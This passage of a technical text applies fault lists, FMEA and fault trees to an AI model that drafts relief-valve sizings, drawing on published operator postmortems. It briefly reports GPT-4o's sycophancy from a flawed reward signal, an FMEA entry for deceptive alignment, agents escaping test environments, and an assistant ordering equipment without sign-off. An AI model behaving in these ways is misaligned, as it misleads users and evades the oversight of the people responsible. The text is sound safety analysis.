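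A language model can also turn a loud fault into a silent one. In another of Wu's incidents, a malformed character made a request fail with "HTTP Error 400", and a logging function wrote that message into a file where the next step expected data. The language model had instructions to find themes in the data, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The assistant delivered this to Wu as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". If the relief-valve assistant's index returned "error 400" in place of a data sheet, the model might read 400 as the latent heat, and the valve would again be a quarter too small.

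Safeguards need their own entries. In Wu's system, 67 automatic checks ran an empty line of code for months and reported a pass each time. Wu discovered this only after breaking a rule on purpose and seeing that no check fired. For human reviewers, Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The software around the reviewer can also fail. Developers told Shah and colleagues about workflows that stalled while waiting for an approval and others that failed to enforce a required verification. At the plant, a failure to enforce verification could send an unsigned draft straight to the purchasing department.

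### What operators have reported

Companies that run AI models seldom publish the dates and causes of their faults. The next table draws on three reports that do so in some detail: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT at the time of OpenAI's report. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are models in Anthropic's Claude family, and Claude Code is its programming assistant.

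| Operator and fault | In service | Share affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: rewards that favoured agreement | 24 to 29 April 2025 | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT once the rollout finished | Early usage signals and user feedback |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 16 September 2025, and longer on Amazon's platform | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | User complaints |
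| Anthropic: a setting that corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No figure | User complaints |
| Anthropic: a compiler defect | Late August to 12 September 2025 | No figure | Anthropic saw it in Haiku 3.5, and user complaints then pointed to Opus 3 |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Most Claude Code users, who kept the default | User complaints |
| Anthropic: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | User complaints |
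| Anthropic: word limits in the model's instructions | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No figure | Tests that removed one line of the instructions at a time |

OpenAI's fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

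Routine tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update. The update counts as a fault because it departed from OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and already discouraged sycophancy.

Anthropic's routing error at first sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Even if each request had only an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, an engineer who made 50 requests would have a one-in-three chance of being affected at least once. The requests were not independent, because the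 routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message was misrouted, a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

The compiler defect had a longer history. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then drawing one from the most likely. On Google's TPU chips, the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, made some of these calculations run at a higher precision than others. As a result, two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the draw. Anthropic's engineers worked around the symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

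The workaround had also been hiding a separate defect in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors depended on how many requests the chips were processing together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. An analyst could easily miss a fault like this, because removing something that looked redundant triggered it.

In the 2026 case, the models were sound, and customers who called them directly noticed nothing. All three faults lay in the product around the models. The worst came from a change that was meant to reduce cost by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, after an idle hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The change had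 passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. A plant that recorded only the model's version number would have seen no change during any of the three faults.

None of the seven faults was caught before release, but they can't be used to estimate how many faults the tests stop, because a fault caught in testing never becomes an incident. Both companies also chose what to publish. The accounts are still good evidence for which faults belong on a list. They show that a fault can last for weeks in a closely watched service, and that users are often the ones who notice it.

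### Origin, form and persistence

Sorting the list of faults helps an analyst see what is missing and which safeguards could work. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each, which gives 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Three questions are enough to classify an assistant's faults: how the fault got in, what the resulting failure looks like, and how long the fault lasts.

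| Fault | Origin | Form | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards that favour agreement | Development, bad decision | Wrong content | Permanent |
| Less reasoning by default | Development, bad decision | Wrong content | Permanent |
| Defect in the token shortcut | Development, mistake | Wrong content | Intermittent |
| Superseded data sheet | Operation, omission | Wrong content | Permanent |
| Instruction planted in a document | Operation, malice | Wrong content | Permanent |
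| Brief overload of the model's servers | Operation, no human error needed | Wrong timing | Transient |

*Origin* covers when a fault entered and why. Development faults enter while people build or train the system, and operational faults arise in use. Avižienis and colleagues also count every later modification as development, so the 2026 changes are development faults for Anthropic. But a plant that had already tested and accepted the assistant would receive the same changes during operation, so its list needs an entry for changes made by the provider.

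Dividing faults into accidental and deliberate is too coarse, because a deliberate decision can be a fault even when nobody intended harm. Anthropic, for example, lowered the default amount of reasoning on purpose because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Avižienis and colleagues call such bad decisions deliberate, non-malicious faults and observe that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. A search for accidental mistakes will miss them, so the analyst also has to examine trade-offs, such as a time limit on index searches or a cap on the length of retrieved passages.

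*Form* separates wrong content from wrong timing, which includes output that comes too early, too late or never. Incident records contain many more timing faults. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, 49.8 per cent involved degraded performance, 35.7 per cent involved failed deployments, and 14.5 per cent were invalid inference, where the service returned a bad answer without raising an error. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60 per cent to the engine that runs the models. About 40 per cent of these engine incidents were timeouts.

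For a relief valve, content faults take priority over timing faults because a late draft is acceptable but a wrong one is not. Timing faults still deserve entries because they can cause content errors. If the call to the calculation tool times out before the tool replies, the model may generate a number itself.

*Persistence* determines whether trying again will help. A transient fault disappears by itself, as happened in 19.7 per cent of the incidents that Chen and colleagues studied. A permanent fault remains until somebody removes it, so a second request will retrieve the same old data sheet. An intermittent fault, like the defect in the token shortcut, remains but acts only under certain conditions. These categories are harder to tell apart in language models because their output is partly random. A permanent defect in training might spoil one draft in ten, so an engineer who repeats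 the request and gets a good draft may conclude that the problem has gone.

### One defect, every copy

A defect in a model's weights is present from the first day rather than developing with age. Every copy has it, including any spare, and similar inputs trigger it in all of them. By contrast, the springs in relief valves corrode at different rates, so two valves from the same factory usually fail at different times. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure rate, keep a spare and replace the part as it ages.

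Suppose that 1,000 plants use an assistant and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a particular defect. If the defects arise independently, as worn springs do, one plant has the defect on average, and the chance that more than five have it is below 0.1 per cent. If the plants all run the same model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every plant has the defect, and otherwise none does. The average is still one plant, but the shared model could put undersized valves on all 1,000 sites at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail together.

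Shared weights also undermine the safeguard of having a second copy of the model check the first. If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance that both are bad is still 1 in 1,000.

A fault in a shared model can affect many people at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Sharing also makes repair easier, because a single fix reaches every copy. OpenAI restored the previous model in about 24 hours, faster than a manufacturer could replace a faulty valve everywhere it was installed.

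Copies of a model can run on different infrastructure, so a fault may affect only some of them. Anthropic's misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the compiler defect did not affect either platform. Some parts of an assistant also wear out. Chen and colleagues list worn-out processors among the causes of incidents, and Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which a program slowly runs out of memory or accumulates rounding errors. For each fault, the analyst should record which copies share it, because a backup helps only if it does not have the same fault.

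### When the list is complete enough

A grid is a good first test. The analyst lists the assistant's parts down one side and the forms of failure across the top, then enters a fault in each box or gives a reason for leaving it empty. Nine parts and four forms (wrong content, too early, too late, missing) make 36 boxes.

The grid also needs rows for the connections between parts. Wu's longest silent failure lasted 60 days, during which the operating system blocked backups even though the backup program and the disk both worked. The same block made the diagnostic tools return nothing, which the monitoring software recorded as normal. A grid that listed only parts would have had no obvious place for this fault.

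The analyst can then compare the list with someone else's. Shah and colleagues sorted their sample into 34 types of fault and surveyed 145 developers, of whom 122 said that the classification broadly matched their experience. Others named gaps, including answers that look right but are logically wrong, agents that misread each other's messages, and human approvals that go wrong. Any of these could lead to an undersized valve. The gaps probably arise because the sample came from developers' reports, which tend to cover things that visibly break. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are scarce in such records because most organisations cannot detect them.

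That bias may matter more as the technology matures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) compared user reports for two generations of Qwen, a family of openly available models. Crashes made up 59.6 per cent of reports for the older generation. Incorrect behaviour rose from 20.8 per cent of reports for that generation to 40.1 per cent for the newer one. An analyst who copies an old list of faults will therefore tend to include too many crashes and too few wrong answers.

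Wu applied a harder test, checking whether a system's audit, as it stood before each of 15 past incidents, could have caught that incident. The audit would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the problem belonged to a category that nobody had thought of. Checks added afterwards would have prevented 13 of the 15 from happening again. These proportions may not carry over to other systems, because this was one small system whose only owner also classified the incidents, with help from an AI model. It is still believable that a list built from past failures is good at catching the same failures again.

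A run of incidents that all fit the list is weaker evidence of a complete list than it seems. The last nine incidents all fit Wu's five broad classes of silent failure. But if each new incident had a 28 per cent chance of falling outside those classes, nine in a row would still fit about 5 per cent of the time. The count also excludes failures that remain undetected.

Such checking cannot prove that a fault list is complete. The chip testers' list is complete only because they decided in advance which faults to count, and it omits shorts between two lines, which can also occur in a real chip. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the choice of fault classes can contain omissions, and that bought-in components may come with unknown faults and incomplete or incorrect specifications. A plant that rents its language model from a provider has this problem with the part it understands least.

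When the known causes run out, the analyst can list effects instead. For every connection between parts, the analyst adds an entry for a wrong but plausible value of unknown cause. One such entry covers old data sheets, misread error messages and causes that nobody has imagined. The analyst can reasonably stop when every part and connection has such an entry, every known incident fits somewhere, and an outside reviewer cannot add a fault that would call for a different safeguard. The analyst should reopen the list whenever a new incident does not fit. Each catch-all entry describes one wrong value with everything downstream working correctly, so these entries do not cover an unknown cause that both corrupts the model's number and disables the checker.

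## Failure mode and effects analysis of a learned component

In FMEA, a team works upward from each part's failures to their effects and scores every failure to decide what to change first, which a list of faults alone does not show. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a United States military standard. The method dates from 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

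### One row of the worksheet

The team keeps a worksheet with a row for each way of failing. For the old data sheet in the relief-valve example, they would fill in a row like this:

1. They state the function: the assistant must supply the latent heat of whatever the vessel now contains.
2. They name a failure mode, here an outdated value.
3. They trace the effect, a valve that is a quarter too small, and score its severity (S) from 1 to 10.
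4. They find the cause, a sheet that nobody removed, and score its occurrence (O) from 1 to 10.
5. They list the existing safeguards, which are the checker's range test and the engineer's review, and score detection (D) from 1 to 10. A 10 means that the failure would almost certainly get through.
6. They multiply the scores to get the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000.
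7. They choose an action, give it to a named person with a deadline, and score the row again once the action is complete.

The detection score is easy to read backwards because a lower number means better detection. Barsalou's description reverses the scale in one sentence, although the examples use it correctly.

Teams need a shared scale for the scores. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) uses one from radiotherapy. An occurrence score of 1 means fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases fail, and a 10 means more than 5 per cent do. A detection score of 1 means fewer than 0.01 per cent of failures go unnoticed, and a 10 means more than 20 per cent do.

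Whether something is a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the part under study. Returning the old sheet is a failure mode of the index and a cause of failure for the language model. To settle this, teams using the car industry's current handbook pick a "focus element", then look for causes one level below it and effects one level above.

### Why "wrong output" is too coarse

The quickest way to put a language model into a worksheet is to give it a single failure mode, "wrong output". Mercolli and colleagues do roughly this for a hospital system that marks tumours on scans for a physician to review. They list one failure mode for the model, a faulty prediction, with three causes, and score each cause by multiplying its ratings for occurrence, severity and detection. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, an improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and a model that is not robust scores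 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest number in their example.

From the score of 240, the hospital can tell that the model needs attention, but not what kind. A missed tumour and a healthy spot marked as a tumour are both faulty predictions. A physician can dismiss the false mark by looking at it, but has to search the whole scan to find the missed tumour.

Engineers usually avoid this problem by deriving failure modes from the function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* describes this as the basis of the car industry's guidelines. It also reviews an older scheme that sorts failures into partial or complete and sudden or gradual. Those words suit a pump better than a draft, which can be complete and punctual and contain one wrong number. For the relief-valve assistant, at least six modes deserve separate entries:

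| Failure mode | Example in a draft | Likely consequence | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | It leaves out the blocked outlet | Undersized valve, if that was the worst event | Comparison with a fixed list of events |
| Invented | It gives a latent heat that no document contains | Valve too small or too large | Looking up the cited source |
| Outdated | It uses the old solvent's latent heat | Undersized valve | Comparing the sheet's date with the plant's change records |
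| Wrong unit | It misreads the unit of a latent heat | Valve too small or too large by a wide margin | Unit and range checks |
| Overconfident | It gives a firm answer for a mixture its equations do not cover | The engineer skims a draft that needs close review | Comparing the request with the equations' stated range |
| Late | It arrives after the order date | Delay | A timer |

No single check catches all six. Looking up every cited source would expose an invented number but not a missing event, which has no citation.

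Two evaluations of AI-written medical text show why the distinction matters, since safeguards aimed only at hallucination would have targeted the rarer problem. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of clinical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47 per cent and omissions at 3.45 per cent, and judged 44 per cent of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' charts. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

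Invented entries can be very small. One summary in the chart study described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe".

### Four rows for the relief-valve assistant

The scores in this worksheet are illustrative. A real team would need the plant's own records to justify them.

| Function | Failure mode and effect | Cause | Existing safeguard | S | O | D | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
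| Supply the latent heat of the present contents | Outdated value; the valve passes 3 kg/s instead of 4 | Nobody removed the old sheet | Range test; engineer's review | 9 | 8 | 9 | 648 | Withdraw a vessel's documents whenever the plant records a change to it |
| List every credible cause of overpressure | Blocked outlet omitted; the valve passes 4 kg/s instead of 5 | The index did not return the drawing of the outlet | Engineer's review | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | Require a reason for including or excluding each event on a fixed list |
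| Send numbers to the tool in the right units | Wrong unit; the valve passes 1.7 kg/s instead of 4 | The sheet prints "300" with no unit | Range test | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Reject any number whose unit does not appear in the source |
| Deliver the draft before the order date | Late draft; the order misses a planned shutdown | The job stalls in a queue | Weekly list of unfinished drafts | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | Alert the engineer after an hour |

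In the units row, the model misreads 300 as British thermal units per pound and converts it to 698 kilojoules per kilogram. The tool then divides 1,200 by 698 and returns 1.7 kilograms per second, less than half the correct flow. The range test has a fair chance of catching 698 because it is high for a solvent. This row therefore gets a better detection score than the row for the old data sheet, where the value of 400 looks normal.

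Each row covers only one failure, which Barsalou lists as a weakness of the method. For example, no row describes an old sheet arriving while the range test is also broken. Fault trees handle such combinations better.

### Occurrence depends on what people ask

A learned component rarely has one failure rate. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested several language models on questions patients might ask about their scans. All of them scored above 97 per cent on explaining terms. On questions about how confident a diagnosis was, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, gave ambiguous or incomplete answers 31.5 per cent of the time and significantly wrong ones 6.2 per cent of the time. Newer models will do better, but the unevenness between tasks matters more for scoring. On the radiotherapy scale, a failure rate of 6.2 per cent gets the worst possible occurrence score, even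 though the same model was nearly perfect at explaining terms.

If x is a type of request, the occurrence of a failure mode is

P(mode) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) × P(mode | x).

Suppose that the assistant omits an event in 0.01 per cent of drafts about familiar vessels and 5 per cent of drafts about unusual ones, and that 5 per cent of requests concern unusual vessels. The overall rate is about 0.26 per cent. If the plant then builds a new unit and the share of unusual vessels rises to 30 per cent, the rate becomes about 1.5 per cent, although nobody has touched the assistant. The team can avoid this by giving familiar and unusual vessels separate rows. (There is also an objection that such rates assume random failure, which bears even more heavily on fault trees.)

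Incident reports alone won't supply these rates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, as well as a count of failures. A plant that logs six bad drafts also needs to record whether they came from 100 requests or 10,000.

Some failures have no usable rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample FMEA entry for the training that aligns an advanced AI system with human wishes. The failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", meaning that the system appears to share its trainers' aims but does not. The entry lists the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero". A team could score that occurrence as 1 or 3 with equal justification, and the choice matters a great deal under the scoring method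 that the car industry now uses.

### The trouble with multiplying

In the worksheet, the late draft has an RPN of 100 and the unit error has an RPN of 90. A team working down the list would deal with the late draft first, although the unit error could burst a vessel:

9 × 2 × 5 = 90, but 5 × 5 × 4 = 100.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* lists the results of an FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre. The top-ranked failure mode was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. It ranked above staff overriding a failed check of the radiation dose, which scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360.

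The scores are ranks, so multiplying them does not make sense. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. On the radiotherapy scale, raising the occurrence score from 1 to 10 multiplies the RPN by ten, while the frequency of failure rises at least 500-fold. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring risk as the probability of a violation times the average severity when one occurs. Their measure requires real probabilities, which are hard to get, and that is why teams turned to ranks.

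Few careful teams relied on the RPN alone. According to Quality Digest, the older car-industry method required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. Under that rule, the unit error would have required attention despite its RPN of 90.

### Action Priority

In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table. Their industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), had previously published separate FMEA manuals, so a supplier selling to both markets had to score its parts against both sets of tables (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). Under the joint handbook, a team looks up its three scores in the table to get an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. SAE International's *J1739*, another FMEA standard, adopted this method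 in 2021.

Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, reproduce the part of the table for severities of 9 and 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 7–10 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | High | High | High | Medium |
| 2–3 | High | Medium | Low | Low |
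| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are priorities for action, not levels of risk. If the rating is High, the team must either improve the safeguards or write down why the existing ones are good enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one of these, and if it is Low, the team may.

The table puts the four worksheet rows in a better order. It rates the old sheet and the omitted event High, the unit error Medium and the late draft Low. It gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Panyukov and colleagues found that RPNs can be as low as 54 for a High rating and as high as 210 for a Low one, so the two methods disagree over a wide range of RPNs.

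Barsalou tested whether the change would save work by generating 10,000 random sets of scores. Acting on every RPN of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, compared with 3,199 for the High priorities alone. Acting on the Medium priorities as well removed the saving. The random scores weight every combination equally, which no real worksheet does, so the more useful result is that 249 of the High cases had an RPN below 100 and would have been skipped by a team using that cut-off.

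Action Priority also has weaknesses. Both radiotherapy entries above are rated High, so Action Priority does not show which to tackle first. A small difference in a score can also have a large effect. The deceptive AI system has a severity of 10 and almost no means of detection, so an occurrence of 1 gives a Low priority and an occurrence of 2 gives a High, although "low but non-zero" could describe either occurrence.

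The old data sheet shows how the method works over several rounds. If the plant withdraws documents whenever a vessel changes, the occurrence score might fall from 8 to 3. That would lower the RPN from 648 to 243, but the priority would stay High. The team then adds a check that compares each sheet's date with the change records. A correction to the handbook from AIAG (2020) assigns a detection score of 7 to a new, unproven test method in car design. If the team borrows that rule, the priority stays High until they have evidence that the check works. Once the check is proven and scores 4, the priority falls to Low. The rule suits language models because people tend to assume that a new safeguard works as soon as they install it.

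Most of the table concerns finding a defect before the product ships, but an assistant also needs safeguards that work while people are using it. The handbook covers these in a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response, which AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists among the major changes. An industry guide from VDA QMC (2025) includes both the standard method and the supplement.

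### How far to trust the scores

A better table does not correct bad scores. At the British radiotherapy centre, staff first scored 34 failure modes separately. For 17 of these, individual scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on the ten-point scale. The staff then agreed on scores in a meeting, which gave them no new evidence about how often anything failed.

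*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital FMEA teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, with the hospital's incident database. The teams left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often, and their scores had no significant correlation with the recorded incidents. Incident databases are also incomplete, so the mismatch does not prove every score wrong. It is still a reason for caution about scoring an AI assistant's failures from experience, because chemical plants have far less experience of bad drafts than hospitals have of missed doses.

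Severity scores for AI failures also currently rest on judgement. Syed and colleagues say this of the ratings in their catalogue of agent failures. They considered how far the harm spreads, whether people can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could detect the failure first. A team that copied those ratings into an FMEA would count detection twice, in S and in D.

For the assistant, the most useful scores are probably the ones that a test could prove wrong. For example, the team can plant 50 old data sheets, count how many reach a signed draft, and use the result to set the detection score (D) instead of arguing about whether it should be 6 or 9.

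### When the repair is retraining

Retraining a model is a much less contained repair than thickening a weak bracket, which leaves most other rows of the worksheet valid. A model retrained to handle units better may also start omitting more events. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair, along with revising a policy or tightening a permission check, and say that evidence expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change.

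The severity scores still hold after retraining, but occurrence needs a new estimate in every row where the model contributes to the failure. Detection may need one too, since reviewers learn to spot the old model's mistakes and the new model may make different ones. If the plant only replaces an old data sheet, the team can keep the scores in rows that do not depend on the index.

Re-establishing a low occurrence score takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure affects fewer than 0.01 per cent of requests, the plant needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 consecutive requests without it. At 20 requests a day, that takes about four years, and the provider will probably have changed the model several times by then. Automated tests are faster but are only valid evidence if the test requests resemble the real ones. The team should therefore record the model version, index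 date and tool version next to each score, and be reluctant to give any model-related row an occurrence of 1.

Developers can instead analyse how they make the model. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies process FMEA, the version designed for manufacturing, to an eleven-step machine-learning pipeline that starts with requesting and collecting data. One failure mode might be a data request that leaves out an unusual type of vessel. Such an entry can remain valid after retraining because the same pipeline will produce the next model. A plant that rents its model can't fill in this worksheet, but it could ask the provider for one.

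### The four levels of AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues offer the most developed FMEA for systems like the assistant. They sort failures into four levels, here with an example of each from the plant:

| Level | What goes wrong | Relief-valve example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, retrieval or infrastructure fails | The index returns the old data sheet |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's cycle of sensing, thinking and acting goes wrong, even if each output looks plausible | The tool times out, and the model does the sum itself and skips the checker |
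| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent acts outside its authority or breaks a rule on safety, honesty or privacy | The assistant orders the valve before anyone has signed |
| 4. Network and governance | Several agents, or the organisation around them, lose or distort information | A second agent reviews the draft using the first agent's summary of the data sheet |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. In a level 2 failure, the agent did not carry out its checks or did not stop when it should have, while in a level 3 failure, the resulting action went beyond what anyone had authorised. One incident can involve both. For example, Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which agents escaped their test environment and affected real systems, and classify this as a failure at all four levels.

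The AI-FMEA lists twelve failure modes and gives the level, typical causes, warning signals and controls for each. For "zombie memory", where an agent keeps reusing information that should have expired, the signals include recurring unsupported statements, and the controls include letting old entries decay. For unsafe actions, the controls include narrow permissions and an independent gate that the agent cannot switch off. A correct answer counts as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, while the system succeeds if it recognises that it lacks support and hands the task to a person.

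That rule would change how the plant records the earlier case, in which a blocked outlet determines the valve size and hides the wrong latent heat. A team that checked only the final size would record the draft as a success, but under AI-FMEA the team would record it as a failure and have a chance to find the old sheet before the wrong value affects a valve size.

The summary table has no columns for severity, occurrence, detection or effect, so it is closer to a list of prompts than a finished FMEA. Each team must still work out what a failure would do in its own setting. The levels work well as prompts because an engineer used to analysing equipment will fill in level 1 without help, but may never think of an assistant that places an order on its own.

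Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA to sort warnings from a system that is already running, whereas other researchers have language models fill in the FMEA tables. They ran an early-stage agent for a financial audit task 220 times on 120 bundles of synthetic documents, some with planted errors, and assigned each warning one of four severity levels. Fixed rules sent 10,210 warnings rated marginal to automatic tracking and 243 rated critical to people, a 43-fold reduction in the number needing human review.

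The monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked everything else. The smaller set of warnings was easier to read, but there is no reason to think it included the planted errors. This suggests that a plant installing a new assistant should fix the connections between parts before scoring how well anything detects a wrong latent heat. The result comes from one system with known defects, so the masking may be weaker elsewhere.

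### What practitioners thought in 2022

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners from six companies between June and August 2022 and asked whether they could use such methods. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none had expertise in safety engineering.

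The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing FMEA with the example of a car tyre, then about ten minutes discussing it with participants, who described how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before. The interviewer did the same for system theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines control and feedback between parts, and alternated which method came first. Nobody completed an analysis, so the findings are first impressions.

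Participants liked the structure and had no trouble naming failure modes, but doubted that they could name them all. They found it hard to divide a model into functions, and one researcher said that in large models "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants suggested listing the product's intended uses or the steps of development instead, which is roughly what the relief-valve worksheet and Torc do, respectively. They also wanted the effect column to include who suffers the effect, and questioned how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined application. Some had already said they struggled to put probabilities on the risks they assess, and one spoke of having "deep uncertainty".

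Several practitioners thought their companies would not make time for FMEA. A product manager said that a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". Hospitals also struggle to find time for FMEA, even when no machine learning is involved. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's and adolescent care proposed 19 subjects for FMEA over six months and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the other eleven.

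### Do learned components need a new failure analysis?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one. They reviewed the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for places where machine learning needs different treatment. They accepted that learned components have their own kinds of fault, for example in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But they held that such faults can only increase the component's error rate, and so cause one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most software fails. They concluded that the standard's existing recommendations apply and that engineers only need new tools for finding the faults.

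The argument fails because it considers only the error rate, and a fault can make a component more dangerous without increasing that rate. Suppose that 2 per cent of the assistant's drafts contain an error, with 1.8 per cent missing a page reference and 0.2 per cent specifying an undersized valve. After the assistant is retrained on flawed data, 1 per cent of its drafts contain an error, with 0.4 per cent missing a reference and 0.6 per cent undersizing the valve. Dangerous failures have tripled even though the error rate has halved.

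Salay and colleagues could rightly reply that the same is true of ordinary software. A hand-written program can return an outdated value, use the wrong unit or finish late, so "incorrect output" would be too coarse a failure mode there too. Failure modes come from the function, whatever technology performs it. To that extent their conclusion holds, and an engineer can use the standard worksheet for a language model.

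Learned components differ from other components in how the scores behave, for two reasons given in the same paper. Salay and colleagues note that an estimated error rate comes with only a statistical guarantee and may not match the error rate in use, and that retraining can produce a different model even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. These problems affect the occurrence column and any score assigned before a repair, but the paper's discussion of FMEA does not account for them.

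Later work also counts against the claim that existing recommendations are enough. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a specialised version of FMEA, which Salay himself helped to develop, for perception models that classify objects. The car industry has since added separate standards for functional insufficiencies and for AI. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a team that relied on ISO 26262 alone would have dismissed a hazard that could cause severe injuries.

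## Fault trees with learned components

An old data sheet leads to an undersized valve only if the checker and the engineer both miss it. A fault tree can show such combinations, but an FMEA worksheet cannot because each row covers a single failure. To build the tree, the analyst works down from the unwanted event and stops at causes simple enough to estimate or fix.

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out fault tree analysis for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described their book as the leading technical source. NASA itself adopted fault trees late. After an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, the agency avoided such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986.

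### Gates and cut sets

The unwanted event is the top event, and the causes at the bottom of the tree are basic events. Gates connect them. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate, all of them have to occur. The probability rules are

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can usually skip the subtraction at an OR gate and just add, which slightly overstates the risk. The AND rule has a shortcut too. If A makes no difference to B, then P(B | A) is simply P(B), and the analyst can multiply the two separate probabilities. This shortcut can understate the risk enormously.

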